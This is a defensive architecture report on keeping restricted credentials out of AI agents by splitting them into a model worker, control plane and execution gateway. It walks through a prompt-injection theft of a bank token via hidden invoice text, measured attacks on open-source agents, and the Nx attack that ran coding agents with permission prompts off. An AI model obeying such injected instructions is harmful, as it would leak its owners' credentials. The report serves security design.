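# Separating the Model Worker, Control Plane and Execution Gateway in AI Systems That Use Restricted Credentials

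## The parts of the design and why they run apart

An AI agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop with tools. The program sends text to the model, which replies with the name of a tool and its arguments. The program then runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round. A tool may search a calendar, run a shell command or move money. For many of these jobs the program needs a credential, which is a password, token or key that an outside service accepts as proof that the caller may act. This report uses the nonstandard term "restricted credential" for a credential whose misuse could do serious harm, or one covered by a law, contract or internal rule that limits who may hold it.

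The easiest agent to build uses one process to read documents from strangers, call the model, keep track of the job and hold the restricted credentials. The alternative is to split the agent so that the part that reads strangers' text has no restricted credentials, and the part that holds them does little else. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, operating-system designers worked out most of the reasons for such a split, and their arguments apply to agents with few changes.

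### One process and one invoice

A process is a running program together with what the operating system keeps for it: a private region of memory, some open files and network connections, and a user account that determines which files it may access. The account need not belong to a person, and servers usually run under their own. A process also has environment variables, which are short named strings it receives at startup. Developers often put credentials there to keep them out of the source code.

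Suppose a small company runs an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. A single process does both, and it has an environment variable called BANK_TOKEN. An invoice arrives with an extra paragraph, in white text on a white background, that asks for an "environment check" and gives a web address to send the results to.

1. The agent extracts the invoice's text and adds it to the model's input. Extraction drops the colour, so the white paragraph looks like all the rest.
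2. The model's reply is a tool call: run the shell command that prints the environment variables.
3. The agent runs it. The shell starts under the same user account and, by default, with a copy of the agent's environment. Its output includes the bank token.
4. The agent adds the output to the model's input, as it does with every tool result. The token now sits in the conversation too, and in any log of it.
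5. The model calls the web-fetch tool with the attacker's address and the token stuck on the end. The attacker reads the token in his own server's log.

Every function in this chain worked as its developer intended. The attack is prompt injection, in which text in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with one that hardware makers solved long ago. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block the execution of anything in it. A prompt has no such marking, because instructions and data arrive in the same stream of natural language and current models cannot reliably tell them apart.

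Pirch and colleagues also tried both halves of the theft on four open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, mostly on recommended default settings, while a monitor attached to the operating system's kernel recorded what it did. An attack counted as a success if it worked once in up to three tries. Reading environment variables and harvesting stored credentials worked only on OpenClaw, which by default runs without a sandbox (a restricted environment for code that the model writes or chooses). Fetching an arbitrary web address worked on OpenClaw, IronClaw and Nanobot, but NemoClaw blocked it. The attacker in these tests was a chat contact rather than the author of an invoice, but the route is the same from the model's reply onward.

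A local agent can keep its credentials out of reach, as three of the four did. This protection did not come from changing the model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models complied with most of them, though some prompts needed rewording and one attack did not succeed within the token budget.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a source-code audit, describes agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot as a pipeline of prompt builder, parser, tool dispatcher, skill loader, memory writer, network client and permission gate. Every stage runs with the agent's full privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one stage. This is the paper's description of the architecture, not a measured result, and the sandboxes that Pirch and colleagues found in some agents are partial exceptions to it.

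OpenClaw's repository published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, and Zhang and colleagues recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. Authorization bypass was the largest class, with 77, ahead of path traversal (31) and command injection (30). These bugs are familiar to web developers, but they are dangerous here because the faulty code runs in a process that also has access to the shell, the browser and the stored passwords.

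The audit gives little reason to think that a company could keep its single process and just scan for such bugs. Detection rules that the auditors wrote from older advisories pointed to the right file for between two thirds and three quarters of later advisories, compared with 14 to 22 percent for the standard rule sets. But on OpenClaw's live code, only 6 of the 50 alarms they checked by hand were real.

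### The four parts

The model worker assembles the model's input, calls the model and turns its output into proposed actions. It holds no credentials for outside systems. The control plane starts, schedules, records and resumes the work, and routes requests between the other parts. It does not act on outside systems itself. The policy store is the protected record of rules for which actions are allowed, for whom and under what conditions. The execution gateway checks an authorised action, attaches the credential and performs the call.

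When the same invoice goes through this arrangement, the white paragraph still reaches the model, and the model may still comply. However, the shell command now prints an environment with no bank token. The attacker can get the model worker to propose a payment using a credential reference, a name such as "bank-payments" that lets a component request a credential's use without seeing its value. The gateway checks the rules, finds no supplier with that account number, and refuses. The attacker no longer gets a token that he could use from his own machine, at any hour, for anything the bank lets its holder do. He can still make requests through the model worker, and some of them may be hard to tell from legitimate ones.

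The parts have to run as separate processes, not as modules in one program. The operating system stops one process from reading another's memory, but an attacker who takes over any function or third-party library inside a process can read all of that process's variables. Running two processes under the same user account adds little protection, since on Linux one can normally read the other's initial environment variables and often attach a debugger to it. The gateway therefore needs at least its own user account, and containers or virtual machines can isolate it further.

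The gateway's design also depends on the kind of credential it holds. A bearer token is a string sent with every request, and the service accepts it from whoever presents it. A signing key stays with its holder, who uses it to compute a signature over each message. The service verifies the signature with the matching public key, so a stolen signature authorizes only the message it was made for. A process that holds a signing key can therefore give out signatures without revealing the key, but a process that holds a bearer token must either share the token or make the call itself. Many web services take bearer tokens, which is the practical reason the gateway makes the call instead of giving the worker a token or signature to use.

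### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints their list of design principles for a university course. One of them is least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. People usually justify this as a way to limit the damage from an accident. Saltzer and Schroeder add that when someone asks whether a privilege could be misused, only the programs that have it need an audit, which in the one-process invoice agent has to cover the PDF reader.

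Complete mediation is the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It requires a foolproof way to identify where each request came from. It also calls for skepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have changed the permission since. For the invoice agent, this means that no payment may bypass the gateway. A spare copy of the bank token in the worker's configuration file would let the worker make payments without the gateway's checks. If the company drops a supplier on Monday, an approval cached the week before must not allow a payment to that supplier on Tuesday.

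The same list recommends refusing by default and granting exceptions, because mistakes are then easier to notice. Somebody complains when a legitimate action is missing from a list of permitted actions and gets blocked, whereas an action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through unnoticed. Incomplete lists of forbidden things account for 16 of the OpenClaw advisories in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

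Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "protected subsystem" for something close to the execution gateway. A protected subsystem keeps its procedures and data in a domain of its own, and code outside it can call it only at designated entry points.

A gateway that checks every request can still check the wrong thing. Hardy (1988) describes the classic case in *The Confused Deputy*, calling it a nearly true story. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. The compiler collected usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named (SYSX)BILL, the file that held the billing records. The operating system found that the compiler had a licence for that directory and allowed the write, and the billing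 records were lost.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there too. It could check for the billing file, but other files were also sensitive. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they took fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy concludes that the compiler ran on authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file. Such a program is a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks its legitimate authority can induce it to use that authority for them.

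The one-process agent has the same problem as Tymshare's compiler, with the invoice's author in the customer's place. Moving the token into a gateway does not fix this by itself. The problem remains if the gateway pays any account the worker names simply because the gateway's token permits the payment.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that whoever presents it may access the object it names. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for his own output file, but he could not give it one for the billing records because he would not have one. A credential reference such as "bank-payments" is not a capability. It is only a name, as (SYSX)BILL was, and anyone who learns it can use it in a request. A specific payment to a specific account therefore needs separate proof of permission. In the four-part design, the approval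 record proves that someone with the right to do so permitted that exact action. Ideally, the record can be used only once and for a limited time.

### Two systems that made the split

*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting the OpenSSH server, which lets people log in to a machine over a network, into separate processes. Before the split, the process that handled a connection kept superuser rights for the whole session because it needed them to create terminals and to use the machine's private key whenever the two sides renewed their encryption keys. The same process also parsed packets from anyone on the internet, so one parsing bug could give a stranger control of the whole machine. The invoice agent also combines privileged access with the handling of untrusted input.

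The divided server works like this:

1. For each new connection the server starts a process that keeps its superuser rights. This is the monitor.
2. The monitor starts a child. The child swaps its user account for an otherwise unused one and confines its view of the file system to an empty directory where it can create nothing. A socket joins the two processes.
3. The child handles all the network traffic. For anything privileged it sends the monitor a short request with a type number.
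4. The monitor keeps track of how far the login has got and accepts only the requests that belong to that stage. At the start there are two: fetch the parameters for the key exchange, and sign. Each may happen once. If any other request arrives, the monitor shuts down.
5. To prove the machine's identity, the child sends a hash of the values that the two sides have exchanged, and the monitor returns a signature. The private key never crosses the socket. Passwords work in a similar way: the child passes on what the user typed and gets back a yes or a no.
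6. Once the monitor has accepted the login, the child exports its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new process with the rights of that user and no others. For a terminal, the monitor opens the device itself and passes over the open connection.

Provos and colleagues counted 17,589 lines of code that run without privilege in the separated version of OpenSSH and 8,391 that still run with it. About two thirds of the code is therefore unprivileged, counting outside libraries, and the share rises to three quarters in OpenSSH's own code. The monitor itself has 900 lines. Login time barely changed, going from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds without compression.

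The designers then reviewed five known flaws, each of which could have given an attacker superuser rights: an integer overflow in packet handling, an off-by-one error in the channel code, a memory bug in the zlib compression library, and faults in Kerberos ticket passing and in challenge-response login. They concluded that the split would have contained all five. The zlib bug is the strongest evidence for the split, because no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found it. The designers were judging their own work, and their estimate that two thirds of future bugs would do no serious harm comes from what they call a "back of the envelope" analysis, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. However, some of the five flaws came to light only after they had built the split, so hindsight is less likely to explain the result. OpenSSH's documentation now lists privilege separation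 as mandatory. A demonstration in MIT's lecture notes includes a live process listing that shows the monitor running as the superuser and the child running under the "sshd" account.

While OpenSSH split one program, Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, took the keys out of every program that needed authentication and put them in a separate process. *Security in Plan 9* (Cox, Grosse and colleagues, 2002) describes this process, called factotum, which holds a user's keys and runs authentication for the user's other programs. When a mail client logs in to a mail server, it passes the server's challenge to factotum, which computes the answer from the password, and the client sends that answer back to the server. The client selects a key by describing it, such as by protocol and server, much as a credential reference does, and factotum keeps the secret fields in its own memory.

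Factotum's designers decided against putting the security code in a shared library, because a library runs in the same memory as the program that uses it, and that program can break the library's rules by accident or on purpose. An agent framework that wraps a token in a helper class has the same weakness. The designers were also concerned about other processes belonging to the same user, so they added one kernel setting that prevents inspection of factotum's memory and another that keeps that memory from being written to disk.

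Factotum has two problems that an execution gateway also faces. First, some older logins send a plain password over the wire. They have no challenge for factotum to answer, so for keys with a special tag it gives the password to the program. Bearer tokens present the same problem, which a gateway avoids by making the call itself. Second, an attacker who breaks into a process on the machine may be able to have factotum authenticate for him without ever seeing a key. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a key to a bank account. Their answer was a confirmation option that can be set on a key, so that the user must approve each use on screen.

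### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail, which had carried a security guarantee since 1997. In his 2007 paper *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, he called some of qmail's security mechanisms half-baked ideas that could have been left out with no loss (quoted in LWN, 2007). He also called least privilege "fundamentally wrong" (quoted in the blog post *Thoughts on the Security of qmail*), because "Minimizing privilege is not the same as minimizing the amount of trusted code" (quoted in a 2018 blog review of the paper). Bernstein counts code as untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, whatever it does.

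Suppose a company moves a token out of its model worker, and its requirement is that no money goes to anyone it does not owe. If the gateway carries out whatever the worker proposes, the worker can still break that requirement. Under Bernstein's definition, all of the worker's code is still trusted code, and so is the model. The 2018 reviewer accepted the overall argument but doubted that least privilege brings a system no closer to security. His doubt seems fair. A thief with the token can do more than one who has to go through the gateway, so removing the token helps, though less than it appears to.

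But Bernstein's own goal of minimizing trusted code depends on the split. A process that holds credentials can be small only if other work is moved out of it. The OpenSSH monitor has 900 lines and factotum's core has "a few thousand" by its designers' account, which is little enough for a careful person to read. The OpenClaw repository had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files when Zhang and colleagues scanned it. If document parsing, prompt assembly and scheduling share a process with the token, all of them are trusted code, however well written.

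Small size is not enough without the split either. Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines, yet Pirch and colleagues got it to run injected tool calls and leak one user's data to another. They add that moving functions out of the core helps only if those functions end up with less privilege and the core controls their access. Bernstein's measure of success, how much code could cause the harm, is still better than counting only the code that can read the key.

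### What the design assumes about the model worker

The whole design assumes that the model worker may be fully under an attacker's influence. Provos and colleagues likewise assumed that an attacker had completely taken over their network-facing child process. Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as "a completely untrusted component" because, based on the research, they see little hope of models becoming resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future.

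The other parts have to treat every message from the worker as text an attacker may have written. This includes the payee, the amount, the summary for the human approver, and any claim that the finance director has already agreed. On most days the worker reads genuine invoices and proposes legitimate payments, but nobody can tell from a proposal whether an attacker is behind it. The gateway must identify a request's sender through the operating system or the network, never from the request's wording. Filters against prompt injection are still worth running because they make attacks rarer, but the argument that the bank token is safe cannot rest on them.

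The design also depends on the operating system keeping the processes apart, as Provos and colleagues assumed too. The gateway's own code must be sound, especially where it parses what the worker sends, because an attacker who controls the worker will attack that interface next. The worker must have no way to write to the policy store. The attacker can also read anything the worker can, so if the worker has a folder of confidential contracts and an open network connection, the attacker can leak the contracts without any credential. OpenSSH's split left a similar gap. It could not stop a compromised child process from opening connections to other machines on the local network, and its designers pointed to separate tools for restricting this.

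## Deciding which component holds what

A team splitting an agent usually starts with one that already works in a single process, and has to decide which component should hold each part. For example, a slightly fuller version of the invoice agent reads suppliers' invoices from a shared mailbox, matches each one to an order in the company's ledger, and pays the invoice. It has a mailbox token, a ledger password, a bank payment key (the BANK_TOKEN of the earlier attack) and an API key for calling the model.

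### From inventory to boundaries

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every credential, every data store, every source of untrusted input and every action that nobody can undo.
2. Go through the program's functions and mark which of these each function needs.
3. Put a process boundary wherever untrusted input would otherwise share a process with authority.
4. For each component that results, assume that an attacker controls all of its code, and write down what he could do. If the answer is unacceptable, move a boundary and try again.

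Listing the credentials means checking database connection strings and the login files that command-line tools leave in a home directory, as well as the configuration file. Many cloud machines also have a metadata service, a local address that gives access tokens to programs on the machine that request them.

The invoice, the email's subject line and the names of its attachments are all untrusted input. The ledger's memo field is also untrusted if staff copy text from invoices into it, and so is everything the model writes after reading any of this. The payment is irreversible. A leak is too, so reading a confidential record counts as an irreversible action if the same code can send data out.

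Marking what each function needs usually shows that little of the code needs a credential. The matching code needs the open orders for one supplier, but not the ledger password. The PDF reader needs only the attachment. Only the few lines that log in to the mail server, the ledger, the bank or the model provider need a credential's actual value.

"Authority" in the third step covers more than credentials. The ledger holds each supplier's bank account number, and the gateway checks payees against it, so an attacker who can edit supplier records can change an account number and then propose a payment that passes the check. The agent's ledger account should therefore be able to mark an invoice as paid but not change a supplier's details, which staff do by another route.

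The same rule applies within the gateway. Mail contains data written by strangers, which should not pass through the process that has the bank key. The company therefore runs its execution gateway as two processes under different user accounts. The intake process fetches mail and relays calls to the model, and the payment process works with the ledger and the bank.

| Component | Credentials held | Destinations reachable | Records writable |
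|---|---|---|---|
| **Before:** single process | Mailbox token, ledger password, bank payment key, model API key | Any internet address; the ledger | Mailbox; whole ledger, including supplier details; job state; its own rules and logs |
| **After:** model worker | Only its own identity | Control plane; intake process | None; it returns proposals |
| **After:** control plane | Its own identity; login for the job database | Job database; policy store; both gateway processes | Job state and job log |
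| **After:** policy store | Its own identity | None; it answers requests | Approval records; rules, which only authorised staff can change |
| **After:** gateway, intake process | Its own identity; read-only mailbox token; model API key | Mail server; model provider | Its own log |
| **After:** gateway, payment process | Its own identity; ledger password; bank payment key | Ledger; bank; policy store | Payments; the paid or unpaid mark on an invoice; its own log |

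The intake process attaches the model API key to the model worker's calls, because the key is a credential for an outside system and a thief could run up a large bill with it. This key is easy to overlook because the worker makes the calls itself. GitHub Agentic Workflows also keeps its model key in a separate proxy.

The result of the fourth step differs for each row of the table. An attacker who controls the model worker can read the invoice and the orders the company passed with it, propose false payments and waste money on model calls. The attacker may also be able to send data out through the model provider, because some providers run web searches on their own servers when a request includes that option. The intake process should refuse such requests. If the same worker process handles the next invoice, the attacker can tamper with that one too, which is a reason to start a new worker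 for each invoice.

An attacker who compromises the control plane can read every job and can drop, repeat or alter requests. He can also pay himself if the payment process relies on the control plane to report that a payment was approved, so the payment process has to check the approval record itself. An attacker who compromises the intake process gains access to the mailbox, and possibly to other accounts, because many websites let anyone who can read an account's email reset its password. The company should therefore not register accounts to that address.

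An attacker who compromises the payment process or can rewrite the policy store can pay anyone, up to the bank's own limits. More boundaries inside the agent would not prevent this, so these two components need the most careful review.

Every row after separation includes an identity. The payment process has to verify that a request came from the control plane and not from another program on the network, so each component needs a workload identity, a verifiable identity issued to a running program. This identity is also a credential, but it works only inside the company's system. A thief who copies the model worker's identity can make the requests the worker could make. If all the components share one identity, the thief can also pose as the control plane, and most of the separation is lost.

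### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went through a similar exercise with Managed Agents, a hosted service for long-running agents that it opened to the public in April 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the first design, in which one container held the session (the record of what had happened), the harness (the loop that calls Claude and passes on its tool calls) and the sandbox where Claude's code ran. The advantages were that a file edit was a direct system call and nobody had to design interfaces between services.

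It also had the same weakness as the one-process invoice agent, because a prompt injection only had to persuade Claude to read the credentials in its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without the old restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but decided that this relied on guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach instead.

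Security was only one reason for the change. Before it, the session was lost when a container failed. Customers who wanted Claude to work inside their own private network also had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

The new design separates the harness, the session log and the sandbox. A session now runs like this:

1. The harness reads the session's events from the log and sends what is relevant to Claude.
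2. When Claude asks for a tool, the harness calls `execute(name, input)` and gets a string back. The harness does not need to know what kind of machine is on the other side.
3. If the tool needs a container and there is none, `provision({resources})` builds one from a standard recipe.
4. The harness writes events to the log with `emitEvent(id, event)` as it goes.
5. If the container dies, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude, which can try again in a new container.
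6. If the harness dies, `wake(sessionId)` starts another. It fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event.

The session log only grows, and it is stored outside Claude's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. When a long job overflows that window, the harness has to summarise or drop old material. Because the log keeps the full record, the harness can recover material it dropped too early by calling `getEvents()` for the relevant events. The invoice company could use such a log to see what the model had read before proposing a strange payment.

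In terms of the four parts, the harness is the model worker, and the session log and the scheduling around it belong to the control plane. A proxy does part of the execution gateway's job for some calls.

In one of two patterns Anthropic used to keep credentials away from code in the sandbox, the credential is bundled with a resource. For a Git repository, the system uses the access token to clone the repository during sandbox setup and adds the token to the local Git remote. The agent can then push and pull without handling the token. Anyone who copies this pattern should check where the token is stored, because ordinary Git keeps a token that is part of a remote's address in a plain text file, which any code in the sandbox can read. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) describes keeping GitHub tokens, among others, in a separate vault.

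In the other pattern, a vault holds the credentials. Claude calls a tool through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and outside tools), and the call goes to a proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy looks up the matching credential in the vault and calls the outside service. The harness never receives the credential, so this pattern also protects the credential if an attacker takes over the loop.

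Many command-line tools do not use MCP and read a key from an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a system that puts a placeholder in the sandbox's variable and swaps in the real key when a request leaves for an approved host. OpenAI does the same for its hosted sandboxes. For mounted storage, Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* instead describes giving the sandbox tokens that open only the directories named in the agent's configuration.

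The placeholder works only when the program sends the key unchanged. A program that computes a signature from the key will sign with the placeholder, and the service will reject the request. If a program exchanges the key for a temporary session token, that token comes back into the sandbox in readable form. A bank that uses either method would need a gateway that does the signing or the exchange itself.

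Storing a credential in a vault also does not determine who may use it. In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, the blogger hi120ki reviewed the service shortly after its launch and found a confused deputy problem. Suppose Alice and Bob each store a Notion token in their own vault in the same workspace. If Bob starts a session and names Alice's vault, the agent works in Notion with Alice's permissions. Anthropic warned in its console that anyone with API access could use a stored credential this way. hi120ki's remedy was to keep ordinary users out of the console and have a separate program choose the vault from the user's verified login. The invoice company needs the same kind of check on who may use "bank-payments".

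### Where the speed came from

Time to first token is the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its reply. Anthropic reports that the new design cut this wait by roughly 60 percent at the median and by more than 90 percent at the 95th percentile. A reader could take reductions this large as evidence that separating credentials makes agents faster.

The gain came from starting containers only when a session needed one. In the old design, every session had to wait while a container started, cloned the repository and fetched pending events, even if Claude only had to answer a question. With the harness outside the container, Claude can begin at once. A team could get the same benefit by delaying its containers while leaving every token in the sandbox, and would see no improvement from moving the tokens out if it still started a container for each session. The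 percentages are Anthropic's own and compare the service with its predecessor, so they do not suggest a similar gain for an agent that never waited for a container.

### Tools on the customer's machines

In May 2026 Anthropic gave customers the option to run the sandbox on their own infrastructure or with a hosting provider they choose. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the agent loop stays on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on the customer's side. Customers can also set up an MCP tunnel, a small gateway inside their network that makes one outbound connection. This lets Claude reach internal tools without exposing them to the internet.

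Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes the arrangement as a work queue. Anthropic puts each session in the queue, and a program on the customer's machine claims it, runs the tool calls Claude requests and posts back the results. Anthropic calls this program an environment worker, but it does the job of the sandbox, not of the model worker. The tools' inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. The invoice company could keep its ledger on its own machines this way, but it would still send Anthropic every order the model looks at.

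The program on the customer's machine has its own credential, an environment key, which lets it take work from one queue and return results. The more powerful Claude API key, which can create sessions, should stay off that machine because the agent's tool calls could read it there. Anthropic's *Security model* recommends a separate environment for each trust boundary when the sandbox runs untrusted code. With that separation, a stolen environment key exposes only one user's sessions.

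Moving the sandbox to the customer's infrastructure deserves less credit than VentureBeat gave it in calling the sandbox architecture "the piece that changes the threat model". The vault and proxy were already part of the April service, and customers who host the sandbox have to supply some of the protection themselves. To keep using placeholders for environment variables, they must run their own proxy to swap in the real keys. Their firewall rules now control where a compromised tool can connect, and because the tool runs inside their network, a lax rule may expose internal systems that the tool could never have reached from Anthropic's cloud.

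### Solace and Coder put the loop elsewhere

Other products divide these responsibilities differently, which affects what an attacker gains by taking over the loop. An attacker who uses prompt injection can steer the model and get whatever its tools allow. Exploiting a bug in the loop's own code gives an attacker more, because he can run his code in that process and get everything in its memory, regardless of what the tools allow. The OpenClaw advisories suggest that such bugs are common enough to plan for.

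In Managed Agents, the harness holds no credentials for outside services, so even the second attacker would find none there. But as long as he kept control, he could read the session and ask the proxy to make calls with that session's credentials.

*How Agent Mesh Manages Workloads* describes how Solace, a maker of messaging software, splits its Agent Mesh into three kinds of process that communicate only through a message broker. The Entrypoint Executor handles logins and user connections, the Agent-Workflow Executor runs the model loop, and the Secure Tool Runtime runs tools written as separate Python scripts or Go programs. Solace does not trust these tools, so it runs them in a separate process from the model loop, where a malicious script cannot read the loop's memory.

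The boundary gives much less protection in the other direction. The loop process holds the model credentials, the session secrets and the agents' working state, and one process may run several agents. An attacker who runs code in that process gets all of this. Built-in tools run there too, as ordinary function calls. If the invoice company added its payment code as a built-in tool, the bank key would be in the same process as the invoice text. Moving that code to the tool runtime would take the key out of the loop but put it among the scripts that Solace trusts least. A separate payment service that the loop can call but not read would be safer than either.

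On a desktop, Agent Mesh runs all three parts in one process, so the operating system no longer separates the loop from the part that handles logins, although Solace maintains that the boundaries "do not move" in this mode. Remote tools still start as subprocesses, but a subprocess under the same user account gets little isolation unless someone turns on the optional sandboxing.

Coder sells software that gives developers remote workspaces, and it runs the agent loop inside its control plane. According to Coder's *Architecture*, the program that runs the loop also serves the dashboard and the API, handles Git authentication, stores the chats, holds the keys for the model providers and has tunnels to the workspaces. Commands run in the workspace, which never gets a model key. An administrator can cut a workspace off from everything except the control plane and the Git server.

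This layout protects reasonably well against prompt injection because the agent has only the permissions of the user who wrote the prompt and can use only that user's workspaces. However, a takeover of the loop would be worse here than in the other two layouts. The control plane both runs the loop and enforces the agent's limits, so someone with code running in the loop could bypass those limits and reach the model keys, the stored chats, other people's workspaces, and the Git access of every user who has connected an account.

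In exchange for this risk, Coder's users have no extra service to install, and the agent reaches a workspace over the same connection as a developer's editor. Coder also connects to a workspace only when a tool needs it, so chats that don't use a workspace start without waiting for one. Anthropic got its faster start from the same kind of delay, but Coder does this while keeping the loop and the credentials in one process.

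### The price of more components

Every component is another program to patch, configure and monitor. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a private beta that lets customers run all of Managed Agents on their side (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). The customer runs the Managed Agents server, a PostgreSQL database and the machines that execute the tools. Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) points out that the customer must also patch the server and database and get the firewall rules right.

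Separation can take more work when there are several groups of users. In *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that the agent's shell has all the rights of the process that runs it, and that each client or level of trust needs its own installation. He considers this a lot of effort for a small team. A bank key may well be less safe in a gateway that nobody has patched for a year than in a single program that somebody maintains.

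Separation also turns function calls into network calls, which adds delay. Anthropic's startup figures mostly measure containers, so a builder can't use them to estimate that delay. OpenSSH is a better guide, although its processes share one machine. Its login time hardly changed after the split. For the invoice agent, a dozen internal requests per invoice would probably take a fraction of a second in total, while the model takes several seconds to read the document. The extra calls would slow down a coding agent that touches thousands of files more, so its file tools should run in the sandbox, next to the files.

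Dividing the system makes debugging harder in one way, because a payment that never arrives could have failed in any of the components. But Anthropic also found its single container hard to debug. A bug in the harness, a lost packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell in the container, which often held a customer's data, so in practice the team could not do it. In either design, it helps to keep a log outside the component that fails. In a divided system, each component should also record the same job number, so that an engineer can follow one invoice from the mailbox to the bank.

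### When fewer parts are enough

A small company may need to build only the model worker and the execution gateway. Suppose it gets 20 invoices a week and each takes a minute to process. The operating system's timer can start the model worker, and someone can run it again if it crashes. The rules fit in a file that the gateway can read and only an administrator can change.

The worker and the gateway must stay separate, and the gateway needs its own record of which invoices it has paid. Otherwise, rerunning the worker could pay a supplier twice. A separate control plane becomes worth having when jobs wait days for approval or when many run at once. Putting its scheduling code in the gateway would mean one less service to run, but it would add a growing amount of code to the process that holds the bank key. Putting the scheduling code in the worker is safer for the key, provided the gateway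 never relies on the worker's reports about earlier steps.

A single process is defensible when the agent reads no text from strangers or holds no credentials worth stealing. An agent that reads only what its owner types meets the first condition until someone pastes in a supplier's email. An agent that summarises public web pages reads plenty of strangers' text, but there is little to steal if its only credential is a model key with a low spending limit. The same is true when a developer tests the invoice agent on invented invoices with a key to the bank's test system.

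A read-only credential is a weaker reason to run everything in one process, because an agent with an open network connection can still leak the ledger. Before choosing a single process, the company should apply the fourth step of the procedure to it and list everything an attacker inside that process could do. If the list includes a payment or leak that the owner would not accept, the agent needs at least a separate worker and gateway.

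## Building a model worker that holds no credentials

Deleting BANK_TOKEN from the model worker's configuration is a start, but secrets also get into a process by routes nobody intended.

### How secrets reach the worker

| Route | How a secret gets there | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | A new process inherits its parent's variables by default | Start the worker with an empty environment and add only the variables it needs |
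| Mounted files | A folder shared with the worker contains `.env` files, SSH keys or the login files of command-line tools | Share only the folder for the current invoice, never a home directory |
| Shell history | Someone typed a password as part of a command, and the shell saved it | Give the worker its own account and an empty home directory |
| Cloud metadata service | Programs on the machine can ask a local address for an access token | Give the worker's machine no cloud role, and block the address |
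| Tool responses | A tool returns a whole record, with a key in one of its fields | Have the gateway return a fixed list of fields |
| Error messages | A failed call prints its full request, including the token | Have the gateway return a short error code and keep the details in its own log |
| Logs | A component logs a token, and the worker can read the log | Give the worker no access to other components' logs, and keep tokens out of them |
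| Pasted text | An employee forwards an email thread that contains a password | Scan incoming text, and change any password that gets through |

Running the worker in a fresh container with an explicit list of contents removes most of the credentials it could otherwise find at startup. The list should be an allowlist, like the one for permitted actions.

An attack in August 2025 showed how many credentials can be stolen from a developer's home directory. According to Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about four million downloads a week. On installation, a script in the package looked for the coding agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. It started whichever it found with permission prompts turned off, and told it to search the home directory for `.env` files, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script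 uploaded the stolen data to a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets, counted 2,349 distinct secrets, of which more than 1,100 still worked when it checked. The script already ran with the developer's rights and could search the disk itself, so the agents saved the attackers some work but gave them no new access.

Coding agents also leak secrets without an attacker. Docker cites GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted code leaks secrets at about twice the usual rate on GitHub. Docker attributes this to agents opening `.env` to find a key's name, which also puts the key's value in the model's input. From there, the value can end up in a test file. A sample file with the real variable names and invented values would give the agent all it needs.

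Tool responses and error messages can bring secrets into the worker while it runs. The gateway has to remove these secrets first, because a filter inside the worker could act only after the worker had received them.

Searching text for secrets protects against accidental leaks better than against attacks. GitHub's *Security Architecture* for its Agentic Workflows product describes a step that searches a run's files for the exact values of known secrets and masks all but the first three characters. This catches a token that a program logged by mistake. It would miss the same token in base64, a common text encoding that an attacker can tell the model to use. Scanners for pasted text have a similar gap, since they recognise only familiar formats. The company running the worker should treat any password that reaches it as leaked.

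### The model key and its proxy

The invoice company's intake process holds the model API key and acts as a proxy. The worker sends its requests without a key to a local address, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them. Someone who stole the key could run up a large bill and, with some providers, could also open files stored under the company's account.

GitHub warns that its model proxy is not a "separate caller-authentication boundary" for code already running in the agent's container. A script that the model wrote on an attacker's instructions can connect to the proxy just as the agent program can, and the proxy cannot distinguish between them because both connections come from the container. Giving the agent program a password for the proxy would not help much, because other code running under the same account could probably read it.

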